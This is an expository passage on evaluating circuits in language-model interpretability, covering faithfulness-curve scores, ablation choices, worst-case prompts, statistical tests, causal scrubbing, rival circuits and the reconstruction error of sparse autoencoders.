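Plotting faithfulness against the number of edges gives a curve that ends at 1, when the circuit contains the whole model. A comparison of two search methods at a single size depends on which size the researcher picks. Mueller and colleagues therefore have their benchmark, MIB, score the whole curve. If k is the share of edges in the circuit and f(k) its faithfulness, the two scores are

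CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk  CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and a perfect score of 1, so lower is better. The benchmark measures f at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and joins the points with straight lines. A method whose circuits scored 1.2 at every size would have a CMD of 0.2 and a CPR of 1.2, which looks better than the perfect score of 1.

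Both scores give little weight to small circuits, because half of the area comes from circuits with more than half of the model's edges. If a method's circuits scored 0 at every size up to 1% and 1 at every size from 2% upwards, its CMD would be only about 0.015. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with 386,713 edges, 1% is nearly 3,900 edges. A method can therefore get a nearly perfect CMD without finding any faithful circuit small enough for a person to read.

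The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task invited teams to improve on the benchmark's results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the outcome. The table gives the CMD for some of the tasks and models.

| Task and model | Random edges | EAP | EAP-IG | Best team entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
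| Names, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Easy science questions, Gemma-2 2B | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 | no entry |

Scores on names and arithmetic left little room for improvement. They were worse for Llama on multiple-choice and science questions, where plain EAP also did better than EAP-IG. The one team that entered the multiple-choice task for Llama did much worse than both methods.

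Some gains in CPR were larger. On the name task, the best entry raised it from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43 in GPT-2 small, and from 2.08 to 2.39 in Llama-3.1 8B. These circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. A set of circuits with an average faithfulness of 2.43 must have a CMD of at least 1.43. The entry with that CPR had a CMD of 0.03, so the two figures must come from different selections of edges.

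The winning teams mostly made existing scores more reliable. One averaged the scores from three gradient methods with those from edge pruning, which it initialized with EAP-IG's scores to save time. Another recalculated EAP-IG's scores on resampled prompts and discarded edges whose effect switched between helpful and harmful. That team also reserved part of the circuit for helpful edges and filled the rest with the edges that had the highest absolute scores.

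### One pair of curves, five thresholds

Researchers who want a single circuit have to pick a point on the curve, usually by fixing the faithfulness they require. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) shows how much depends on that choice. Elimadi investigated whether a model with tidier internal representations also has smaller circuits, and further trained two copies of GPT-2 small on the same billion tokens. The standard copy was trained on ordinary text. For the robust copy, half of the training objective came from adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to make the model's predictions worse. Both copies still got more than 99% of the name prompts right.

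Elimadi ranked the edges of each copy with EAP-IG and measured faithfulness at a fixed series of sizes. These are the smallest sizes tested that reached each threshold:

| Faithfulness required | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model looks simpler at a 70% threshold. The two models are tied at 80% and 85%, so a study that used only the common 85% threshold would have reported no difference. The robust model needs a quarter as many edges as the standard model at 90% and an eighth as many at 95%.

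The underlying scores explain the reversal:

| Edges kept | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Robust model | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

In this search, the standard model's curve rises quickly to 0.87 and then nearly flattens. Going from 1,000 to 8,000 edges adds only 0.04. Reaching 95% takes 16,000 edges, about half of the model, and a circuit of that size barely simplifies the model.

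The eightfold difference at 95% is uncertain because Elimadi tested no sizes between 1,000 and 2,000 edges or between 8,000 and 16,000. The true ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 16. The robust model's fidelity also reaches 0.97 at 2,000 edges but falls to 0.92 at 4,000, and it stays above 0.95 only from 8,000 onwards. If the larger circuits must pass as well, the robust model's advantage shrinks to a factor of two (8,000 edges against 16,000).

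Faithfulness can fall as a circuit grows because some added edges work against the right answer. With 64 edges, both models' circuits scored about −0.5, worse than ablating everything. Elimadi suggests that ranking edges by absolute score adds harmful ones before the helpful ones that outweigh them.

Which model appears simpler also depends on how the area is calculated. Elimadi calculated the area under each curve with size on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits much more weight, and the standard model scored higher, at 0.87 to 0.60. Applying the benchmark's CMD formula, where lower is better, to the same measurements favors the robust model, with roughly 0.04 to the standard model's 0.06.

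When Elimadi repeated the comparison, all four robust models that passed the study's checks again needed fewer edges than the standard model at the 90% and 95% thresholds, as did a robust model trained on a different collection of text. At 70%, the standard model had needed fewer edges in the first comparison, but with the other text it needed 1,000 and the robust model 512. These results cover one small model and, for the matched comparison, one task. Khadka's 211 edges for the name task aren't comparable with these sizes because they came from a different search and a different score.

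### Breadth: how many prompts the circuit covers

Size and faithfulness also depend on the prompts. On a version of the name task with only one sentence template, ACDC came close to edge pruning at larger circuit sizes, but with 30 templates it fell well behind. So besides size and faithfulness, a circuit has breadth, the range of prompts on which it works.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) measured breadth by writing 32 variants of four tasks. The variants changed the wording, complexity or subject matter but kept the rule that determines the right answer. The name task, for example, had versions with two people and three people. For each variant, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges and then tested it on related variants. A circuit failed to transfer if it scored lower than the other variant's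 own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

Across three models and 136 pairs of variants, the circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in one direction in 86, and in neither direction in 7. But 101 of the pairs came from one task, entity binding, in which the model must recall which object is in which box, and the results varied a lot between tasks. Circuits for continuing a repeated sequence transferred both ways in all nine pairs, while circuits for the name task did so in only 3 of 21. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven name-task pairs transferred both ways.

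Some of the failures were large. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the circuit for recalling the first object in the list scored 0.93 on prompts about that object and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Someone who tested only the first position might have concluded that the circuit explained how the model recalls objects in general.

When one task's circuit works on a second task but not the reverse, it may contain the second circuit's mechanism and more, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap. Hanna and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between two tasks. Their circuit for naming a word's category scored 0.61 on matching capitals to countries, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on categories. The category circuit was much larger, and including more of the model probably helped it work on other tasks.

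A circuit can be highly faithful on a broad set of prompts even if the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts. Rai and colleagues found separate circuits for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1 8B. Neither worked on the other task, with the addition circuit scoring −0.17 on entity binding and the entity-binding circuit scoring 0.12 on addition. A search on an equal mixture of both kinds of prompt found a circuit that, like the other two, contained 5% of the model's edges. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as the specialised circuits. Of its edges, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 28% in both. It was essentially the two circuits combined, which one couldn't tell from its scores alone.

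In this case the researchers knew they had mixed two tasks, but a single task may also involve several mechanisms that nobody knows to separate. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their patterns of edge scores before searching, so that each group gets its own circuit. They treat the groups as hypotheses about the model's mechanisms. If the hypotheses are right, a full account of the task needs several circuits, each with its own explanation, even if each explanation is short.

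### Circuits for a single prompt

*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) found that the usual methods have more difficulty finding a good circuit for a single prompt than for a set of prompts, even though a single-prompt circuit has the least breadth possible. In GPT-2 small, the 1,000-edge circuits that EAP-IG found for individual name prompts recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, while one circuit of the same size for the whole set of prompts recovered about 65%. Averaging over many prompts seems to remove noise from the edge scores.

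The usual faithfulness score also becomes erratic on a single prompt, because the clean and corrupted values may be close together. On one marketing question, the model's preference for the right answer was −0.04 on the clean prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one, and a circuit scored 0.10. That gave a faithfulness of 2.15, although the circuit preferred the right answer and the model did not. Wu and Barez use this score instead:

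1 − min(|clean − circuit| / |clean − corrupted|, 1)

It penalises overshooting and undershooting equally and never leaves the range from 0 to 1. For the marketing question, it is 0.

One search method used GPT-4o to rephrase each question nine times. It ran EAP-IG on the original and every paraphrase, built a circuit from each set of scores, tested all ten circuits on the original question, and kept the best. For Llama-3.2-1B on multiple-choice exam questions, this method reached an average score of 0.6 with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model. Running EAP-IG on the original question alone took 200,000 edges, or 51.7%, to reach the same score. The model and questions were the same, so the fortyfold difference is due to the search. A researcher who saw only the larger figure might have concluded that the model's answers depend on too many edges for a small circuit to explain.

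Keeping the best of ten circuits carries a risk because the score compares one number on one prompt, and some circuits may match it by chance. Wu and Barez offer some evidence against this. For one name prompt, they compared ten single-prompt circuits of 500 edges with a circuit for the whole task, and 66 edges appeared in all of them. In a separate test on gender bias, they used the circuits to locate gender-related features and switched those features off. This reduced the bias by 0.81 logits with the best-scoring circuits and by 0.23 with the worst, so better scores went with more useful circuits, at least on the 32 prompts tested. But a score of 0.6 still leaves a large gap, and 5,000 edges are far too many for a person to follow.

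### What the edges do

Like the scores for hand-built circuits, these curves test the choice of edges, not the explanation of what those edges do. Two researchers could explain the same 1,000 edges in contradictory ways, and the faithfulness curve would be identical.

Bhaskar and colleagues warn that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them. A better search yields a circuit with fewer edges or a closer match, but researchers still have to work out what the edges carry and test that explanation separately.

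Interpreting the parts of a circuit becomes harder as the circuit grows. Conmy and colleagues automated only the patching experiments and left the interpretation to the researcher. They could make sense of their 68 edges for the Greater-Than task because earlier researchers had already studied the same components by hand. No such earlier work existed for the 1,041-edge circuit in CodeLlama-13B. Bhaskar and colleagues examined one small region, formed a conjecture about it, and left the rest of the circuit unexplained.

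## Control tests: does a high faithfulness score mean the explanation is right?

Wang and colleagues measured the name circuit's score of 87% using one method of ablating the rest of the model and one method of averaging over prompts. Researchers have since put this circuit and several others through harder tests by changing the ablation, looking for the prompts where the circuits do worst, comparing the circuits with random ones, and searching for other circuits that score just as well.

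### The same circuit under different ablations

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, took published circuits and varied only the way of testing them. They list six choices that a researcher makes in any such test. The first four are how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output, what replacement value to use, and which token positions to ablate. The researcher also chooses whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared used the same combination of choices.

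The published name circuit lists particular connections between heads at particular token positions. But Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads, which left in place every connection between two of the circuit's heads, including those the circuit doesn't list. The circuit that scored 87% therefore included more connections than the published one. When Miller and colleagues ablated the unlisted connections too, the median score rose well above 100%.

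Other changes also affected the score. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically clear only for ablations of heads. Ignoring the circuit's token positions lowered the scores, and using more prompts to calculate the mean raised them. The circuit did consistently better on prompts that mention the repeated name first.

The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, with an average of about 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and dividing first gives their circuit a much higher score. Neither order is clearly better, since dividing first gives enormous weight to prompts on which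 the model hardly prefers either name. But the scores for single prompts vary widely, which the 87% doesn't show. The middle half of them spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

Two other circuits were just as sensitive. One completes Python documentation in a small model without MLP layers, and it did much better under mean ablation than under resample ablation when edges were ablated. The other helps a 2.8-billion-parameter model recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Its accuracy fell to zero under resample ablation, because each corrupted prompt named an athlete from a different sport and pushed the model towards that sport. The original study of this circuit was only meant to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the zero accuracy does not refute it.

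Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly because its weights were compiled with Tracr instead of trained. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit needs the edge, but resample ablation replaces it with identical information from another input, so the circuit can omit the edge. Conmy and colleagues had used resample ablation in their search methods but compared the results to a "true" circuit based on zero ablation, and the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both and made all the methods work on edges, every method recovered the true circuit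 perfectly.

One reply is that the correct ablation depends on the question. Zero ablation tests what the model needs to produce the behaviour from nothing, including whatever determines that a name should come next. Mean ablation over name prompts preserves the expectation of a name, so it tests only how the model picks the right one. A mean over ordinary web text would remove that expectation as well. Miller and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend that researchers describe the test precisely and test a circuit at the level at which they specify it, using edge ablation for a list of edges.

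The reply explains part of the variation, but averaging over seven prompts per template doesn't correspond to any question researchers are asking. The more of the model an ablation leaves running outside the circuit, the shorter the circuit can be, so one can't compare the lengths of two circuits without knowing what each test left in place.

### Ordinary prompts on which the circuit fails

A circuit can match the model on average and still give different answers on particular prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such prompts by running each of three hand-found circuits on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. They measured the KL divergence between the model's full output distribution and the circuit's. The table gives the results for pairs matched as in the original datasets. For example, two paired name prompts mention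 the same place and object.

| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the model puts all its probability on one answer, a divergence of 7 means the circuit gives that answer a probability of about 0.1%. The prompts on which the name circuit does worst look ordinary. One describes Stephen and Jacob having fun at a house and ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model's top answer is "Stephen", but the circuit's is "Jacob", to which it gives nearly 700 times the probability of any other token. On all ten of the worst matched prompts that the paper lists, the circuit's top answer is the giver's name.

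Eight of those ten prompts involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, which are only three of the dataset's eight objects. The researchers speculate that some parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. Grouping all the prompts by object supported the pattern, but the circuit also did badly on some other objects, and nobody has identified the parts responsible.

The researchers also paired clean and corrupted prompts freely, so that the two could differ in place and object as well as names. The published account of the name circuit mentions neither places nor objects, so they argue that scrambling these should do no harm. But the mean divergence rose from 0.59 to 5.15. The experiment doesn't show whether information about the place and object affects the answer through parts that the account omits, or whether the mismatched activations disturb the model in some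 other way.

The Greater-Than circuit did much better. On its ten worst freely paired prompts, its top answer always matched the model's. The explanation of the task also accounts for which prompts were worst. A year ending in 94 leaves only five valid completions, whereas the corrupted prompts end in 01 and allow nearly every completion. A small circuit can therefore be reliable across its whole dataset, at least on a task as narrow as this one.

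Sampling is a limited test of the worst case. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove that with 1,736 independent pairs, one can be 99% confident that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. This bounds how often large failures occur but not how bad the remaining 1% can be, which is what matters to someone looking for inputs that break the explanation.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

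A score of 87% is also hard to interpret without knowing what a worse circuit would get. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests.

A circuit passes the equivalence test if it outperforms the full model between 40% and 60% of the time. In the independence test, the researchers remove the circuit and check whether the rest of the model's scores are still related to the full model's scores. If they are, the circuit is missing something relevant. The minimality test compares each edge with edges that should be useless. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges, and record how much the score changes. An edge of the original circuit fails if removing it changes the score no more than removing the random edge did.

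The tests covered two compiled models and four circuits that researchers had found by hand. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences. For example, it completes "Durs" with "ley" when "Dursley" has appeared earlier.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled models | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
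| Names | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled models show that a circuit can pass all three tests. The two circuits from GPT-2 small passed none. The induction and documentation circuits did better, but they come from much smaller models. A pass means only that the test found no violation in the data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss one.

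The failures also need careful interpretation. The equivalence test measures how often the circuit outscores the model, but not by how much. A circuit that always scored slightly below the model would fail, while one that scored far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. This may be why the Greater-Than circuit failed this test despite its small divergences in the worst-case test. The minimality test removes one edge at a time, so if two edges were interchangeable, it would classify both as unnecessary, unlike Wang and colleagues' version.

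Still, the published circuits contain some unnecessary edges. When Shi and colleagues removed edges from least to most important, they could delete about half of the Greater-Than circuit and about a fifth of the name circuit without changing faithfulness.

The published name and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than most random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Random circuits of that size are easy to beat, because they probably lack something essential. If each edge had an independent 90% chance of inclusion, a particular set of 50 edges would all be included in only about one in 200 random circuits. Still, the comparison rules out the possibility that the published circuits are arbitrary pieces of the model.

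Shi and colleagues also found that removing any of the four hand-found circuits did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. But with resample ablation, removing the whole of GPT-2 small did less damage than removing just the name circuit or the Greater-Than circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by, especially with resample ablation.

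### Causal scrubbing: testing what the parts are supposed to do

These tests all concern the list of parts. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a method that can also test what the explanation says each part does. The researcher writes the explanation as a small graph and states which component of the model corresponds to each node. The explanation implies that certain activations should be interchangeable, and an algorithm swaps them at random.

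Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs "true" if the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the explanation, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines the two results. The third number and a further component, C, play no part. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test works backwards from the output:

1. The explanation treats D's activation as a plain true or false, and here it is true. The algorithm picks another input for which it is also true, such as (1, 9, 2), and works out what D should receive for that input.
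2. On (1, 9, 2), the first number is not greater than 3. A's activation can therefore come from any input with that property, such as (2, 8, 4).
3. The second number is greater than 3, so B's activation can come from, say, (6, 5, 0).
4. C supposedly doesn't matter, so its activation comes from a random input.

D now runs on activations from three unrelated inputs. The algorithm can also make swaps earlier in the network, since the explanation implies that A would work equally well if its second and third numbers came from other inputs. If the explanation is right, the network should still output "true". The algorithm repeats this for many inputs and compares the average performance with that of the intact network.

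A vague explanation passes causal scrubbing easily. An explanation in which every component matters and no two inputs are interchangeable permits no swaps, so performance can't fall. Each part that an explanation leaves out, and each distinction it ignores, permits more swaps. The drop in performance therefore measures how much fidelity a simpler explanation loses, which makes causal scrubbing unusually relevant to brevity.

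Redwood Research replaces a part's activations with activations from other inputs, rather than zeros or averages, because "this part doesn't matter" usually means that the part's output contains no relevant information about the particular input, not that the model ignores the output altogether. A random activation removes that information while keeping the output's usual range of values. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can't rule out every wrong hypothesis. The method checks whether the model and the explanation treat the same inputs as alike, but not how an activation encodes the difference between inputs that aren't alike.

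One of the researchers who found the name circuit later tested it with causal scrubbing. Paths in the circuit received the original prompt, and all other paths received a prompt with the same template but different names. The scrubbed model kept 50% of the logit difference when the circuit's paths could pass through every MLP layer, as in the original study. It kept 22% when the hypothesis also restricted which MLP layers could take part. Results varied greatly between prompts, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points.

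Two differences between the tests probably explain why 50% is so far below 87%. Resample ablation was more destructive here than mean ablation, and causal scrubbing selects paths, whereas the original test selected heads. In the original test, a name mover could still read everything the induction heads wrote, including along routes that the circuit doesn't list. The researcher thought the circuit was probably still one of the best small sets of paths for describing how the model does the task, but that many other paths also matter, and nobody has a good way to describe them succinctly. If so, the missing fidelity comes from many small contributions, and a better choice of a few paths would not recover it. This is one researcher's best guess from about 100 prompts, and a different set of units might make the rest easier to describe.

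The experiment tested only the connections between components. It did not assign a meaning to any head or make swaps between prompts that are equivalent under the three-step explanation, so the circuit could have passed even if that explanation were wrong.

Other evidence suggests that the published algorithm is at least incomplete. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior* (2024) tested GPT-2 small on variants of the name prompts for which the algorithm should fail. The model still did well, reusing every component of the circuit and adding only some input edges, through a mechanism the paper calls "S2 hacking". GPT-2 small was also usually right on Wang and colleagues' prompts that repeat both names, where a model that only ruled out repeated names would have to guess. The list of components fit these cases better than the description of what the components do.

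### Several circuits for one behaviour

Geiger and colleagues (2025) bring causal scrubbing, path patching and circuit analysis into one mathematical theory, causal abstraction. Roughly, an algorithm explains a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. But several algorithms can meet this condition for the same network, as Méloux and colleagues found in their tiny networks. They also found single algorithms that matched different parts of the same network.

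Those networks were small enough to check every candidate, which is impossible in a language model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead used a search that penalized reusing edges from circuits already found. The search resembled edge pruning but used zero ablation. On the name task in GPT-2 small, it found two circuits that ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

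They then ran the search 20 times. The circuits for the name task averaged about 930 edges and 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them. When they left out the penalty and varied only the random starting point, still only 20 edges appeared in every circuit. Older methods were unstable too. ACDC's circuits changed when the researchers reordered the heads within a layer, and EAP's changed when they used different names in the prompts.

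Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a model has many distinct mechanisms for the same task and that, unlike backup heads, all of them are active in normal operation. They also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. If each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the output, a circuit's answer depends on the sum of those amounts, and different sets of edges can have the same sum, as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 do. The number of possible sets grows so quickly with model size that some will inevitably have nearly the same sum. Those sets give the same answer, because small differences in the sum don't change which answer ranks first.

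The experiments are weaker evidence for this conclusion than the overlap figures suggest. Accuracy is a lenient score, since the circuit only has to rank one name above another. When the researchers ran edge pruning with a similar objective, the two least similar circuits for the name task overlapped by 6%, compared with 34% when the circuits had to match the model's full output distribution. They attribute the higher overlap to edges that serve the rest of the distribution and not the task, but it could also have risen because the stricter test eliminated some of the false candidates.

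A circuit that works in isolation isn't necessarily an independent mechanism in the intact model, either. Removing the first of the two name circuits from the model left 93% of the second circuit's edges in place, along with nearly everything else, but accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing would give. Either the few shared edges are disproportionately important, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit. The first explanation seems more likely, because the 11 edges common to all 20 circuits reach more than 90% accuracy by themselves.

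From those 11 edges, the researchers extracted a three-edge circuit with an accuracy of 86.7%. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer to the value input of one head in the eleventh layer, and from there to the output. By the usual standards, finding such a small circuit for the name task is a remarkable result.

But the circuit probably doesn't work the way the full model does. It includes nothing that feeds the head's query or key, so the head has no basis for attending to one token more than another. The head is the negative name mover that McDougall and colleagues studied, which lowers the score of tokens it attends to. If it attends to every token equally, it will lower the score of "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. The circuit would then get the right answer by counting names, whereas in the intact model other heads direct the name movers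 to "Mary".

The three edges do matter in the intact model, though perhaps for other reasons. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%, worse than guessing. When the search had to avoid all three edges, it found no good circuit for the full set of name prompts. It did find accurate circuits once the researchers split the prompts by which name comes first, so the supposedly essential core was essential only when the prompts were grouped together.

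If rival circuits differ only in which interchangeable heads they use for the same steps, the disagreement does little harm to a short explanation. But if they reach the answer by different methods, an explanation that is true of one circuit may be false of another, and equal faithfulness scores give no reason to prefer either. Choosing the shortest circuit doesn't solve this, because the three-edge circuit is the shortest and probably the most misleading. The choice requires other evidence, such as swaps in the intact model or predictions about new prompts.

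Listing all the alternatives is possible, but it makes the explanation much longer. The 20 circuits for the name task together contain 7,382 edges, eight times as many as the average circuit and nearly a quarter of the edges in the model's graph. Some of those edges may be accidents of the search, so the total is not an estimate of how many the model uses. But a researcher who publishes only one of the 20 circuits leaves out most of the edges that appear in the other 19.

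## What sparse feature dictionaries leave unexplained

The circuits discussed so far consist of attention heads, MLP layers and the connections between them. These parts serve many purposes, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to replace them with units that are easier to interpret. It approximates the activations at one place in the model as a sum of a few features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Because the sum is not exact, an explanation in terms of features loses some fidelity before anyone chooses a circuit. Researchers call the part of the activations that the sum leaves out "dark matter".

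### The encoder, the decoder and the penalty

The encoder multiplies an activation vector x by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies a function that sets most of the results to zero. This gives a list with one number per feature, the feature's strength. The decoder contains a dictionary with one direction per feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results, plus a constant vector, to get the reconstruction x̂. In the standard version, training minimises

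loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty for using features. Researchers would rather penalise the number of active features, L0, but Barez and colleagues explain that L0 changes only in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Researchers also fix the length of every dictionary direction at 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the feature strengths and lengthening the directions, without turning any feature off.

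The penalty weight λ sets the balance between brevity and fidelity. Suppose an activation is the sum of three perpendicular features with strengths 3, 1 and 0.4. The loss is lowest when each recorded strength is the true strength minus λ/2, or zero if that would be negative.

| λ | Recorded strengths | Active features | Share of squared length missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 3 | 0.3% |
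| 1 | 2.5, 0.5, 0 | 2 | 6.5% |
| 3 | 1.5, 0, 0 | 1 | 34% |

Part of this error comes from the penalty rather than from omitted features. With λ = 1, the SAE keeps two features but records both as too weak. If it kept the same two at full strength, only 1.6% would be missing. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest features on each token, so the researcher chooses k instead of λ.

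Gao and colleagues trained sparse feature dictionaries on GPT-4 activations and fitted a formula for the error that remains after training. The table shows the error this formula gives, calculated from the published coefficients, as a share of the error from always predicting the average activation.

| Features in the dictionary | 32 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
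| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

At 16 million features, making the description four times as long removes less than a quarter of the error. The last row extrapolates far beyond any dictionary trained in the study, but the formula fitted the measurements much better with an error floor than without one.

The number of active features is also an incomplete measure of an explanation's length. An unlimited dictionary could contain a separate entry for every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature, which would explain nothing. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) therefore choose the dictionary's size by counting the bits needed to state which features are active and how strongly.

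### From missing variance to missing capability

The simplest measure of what a dictionary misses is unexplained variance, the share of the variation in activations that its reconstruction does not reproduce. This share differs greatly between dictionaries. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite a dictionary for GPT-2 small that explains 93% of the variance with 65 active features out of 25,000. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that dictionaries of three sizes for Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, each explained at least 65%.

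A second measure is how much the model's cross-entropy loss rises when researchers replace the original activation with the reconstruction. This loss is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next. Many papers compare the rise with the one caused by zero ablation, which replaces the activation with zeros. If the loss is 2.0 in the intact model, 2.2 with the reconstruction and 12 with zero ablation, the reconstruction avoids 9.8 of the 10-unit rise and scores 98%.

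This nearly perfect score is misleading because setting a whole layer's residual stream to zero destroys the model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well against it. Gao and colleagues prefer to express the loss as the pretraining compute needed to train a model of the same kind to that loss. If a model trained with a tenth of the original model's compute also has a loss of 2.2, the dictionary in the example recovers only 10% of the compute.

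The largest GPT-4 dictionary in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" had 16 million features and learned from 40 billion tokens, using activations from one layer about five-sixths of the way through the model. Replacing those activations with the dictionary's reconstruction avoided 98.2% of the rise in loss caused by setting them to zero, but GPT-4's loss still rose to the level expected from about 10% of its pretraining compute. The two figures differ so much because loss falls slowly as compute increases, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute. The comparison uses only average loss, so it doesn't establish that the modified GPT-4 has the same abilities as a model trained with a tenth of the compute, or that the two fail on the same texts.

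These are 2024 results for a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) gives newer figures for open models, using dictionaries of 8,192 features on image captions. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the residual fell from 0.28 with 32 active features to 0.24 with 64 and 0.22 with 128. For the 1-billion-parameter version, it fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and 0.20. These residuals measure reconstruction, not prediction, so they can't be converted into compute, but they also show small gains from much longer descriptions.

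Variance is also a poor guide to which parts of an activation matter. Shi, Li and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Gurnee and others identified directions by their effect on the probability of producing particular words. Sixteen of these directions typically captured only 6–7% of the variance in the model's representation of a concept. When the researchers swapped that component for another concept's, the new concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the representation. The result comes from a developer's own report on proprietary models, and nobody appears to have replicated it. It also doesn't show how much of the important component an SAE would miss.

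Conversely, feature dictionaries may make explanations longer than necessary by including detail that the model hardly uses. Shi, Li and colleagues also cite Braun and others, who found that an ordinary SAE had 593 features for the direction with the most variance at one site, although that direction had almost no effect on the output after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output had two features for it.

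Gao and colleagues also tested how much performance remains when written rules replace the features. For each feature in GPT-2 small, an automatic method found short token patterns, some with wildcards, that made the feature active. The researchers predicted the feature's strength from those patterns alone, decoded the predictions and inserted the result into the model. The resulting loss therefore measures the quality of the explanations as well as the features. The rules explained more of the model than statistics about pairs of adjacent tokens would, and the loss was lower with larger, sparser dictionaries. Having more features active at once improves the reconstruction but makes token-pattern explanations worse, so the dictionary with the most faithful features need not give the most faithful readable explanation.

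### Predicting the error from the activation

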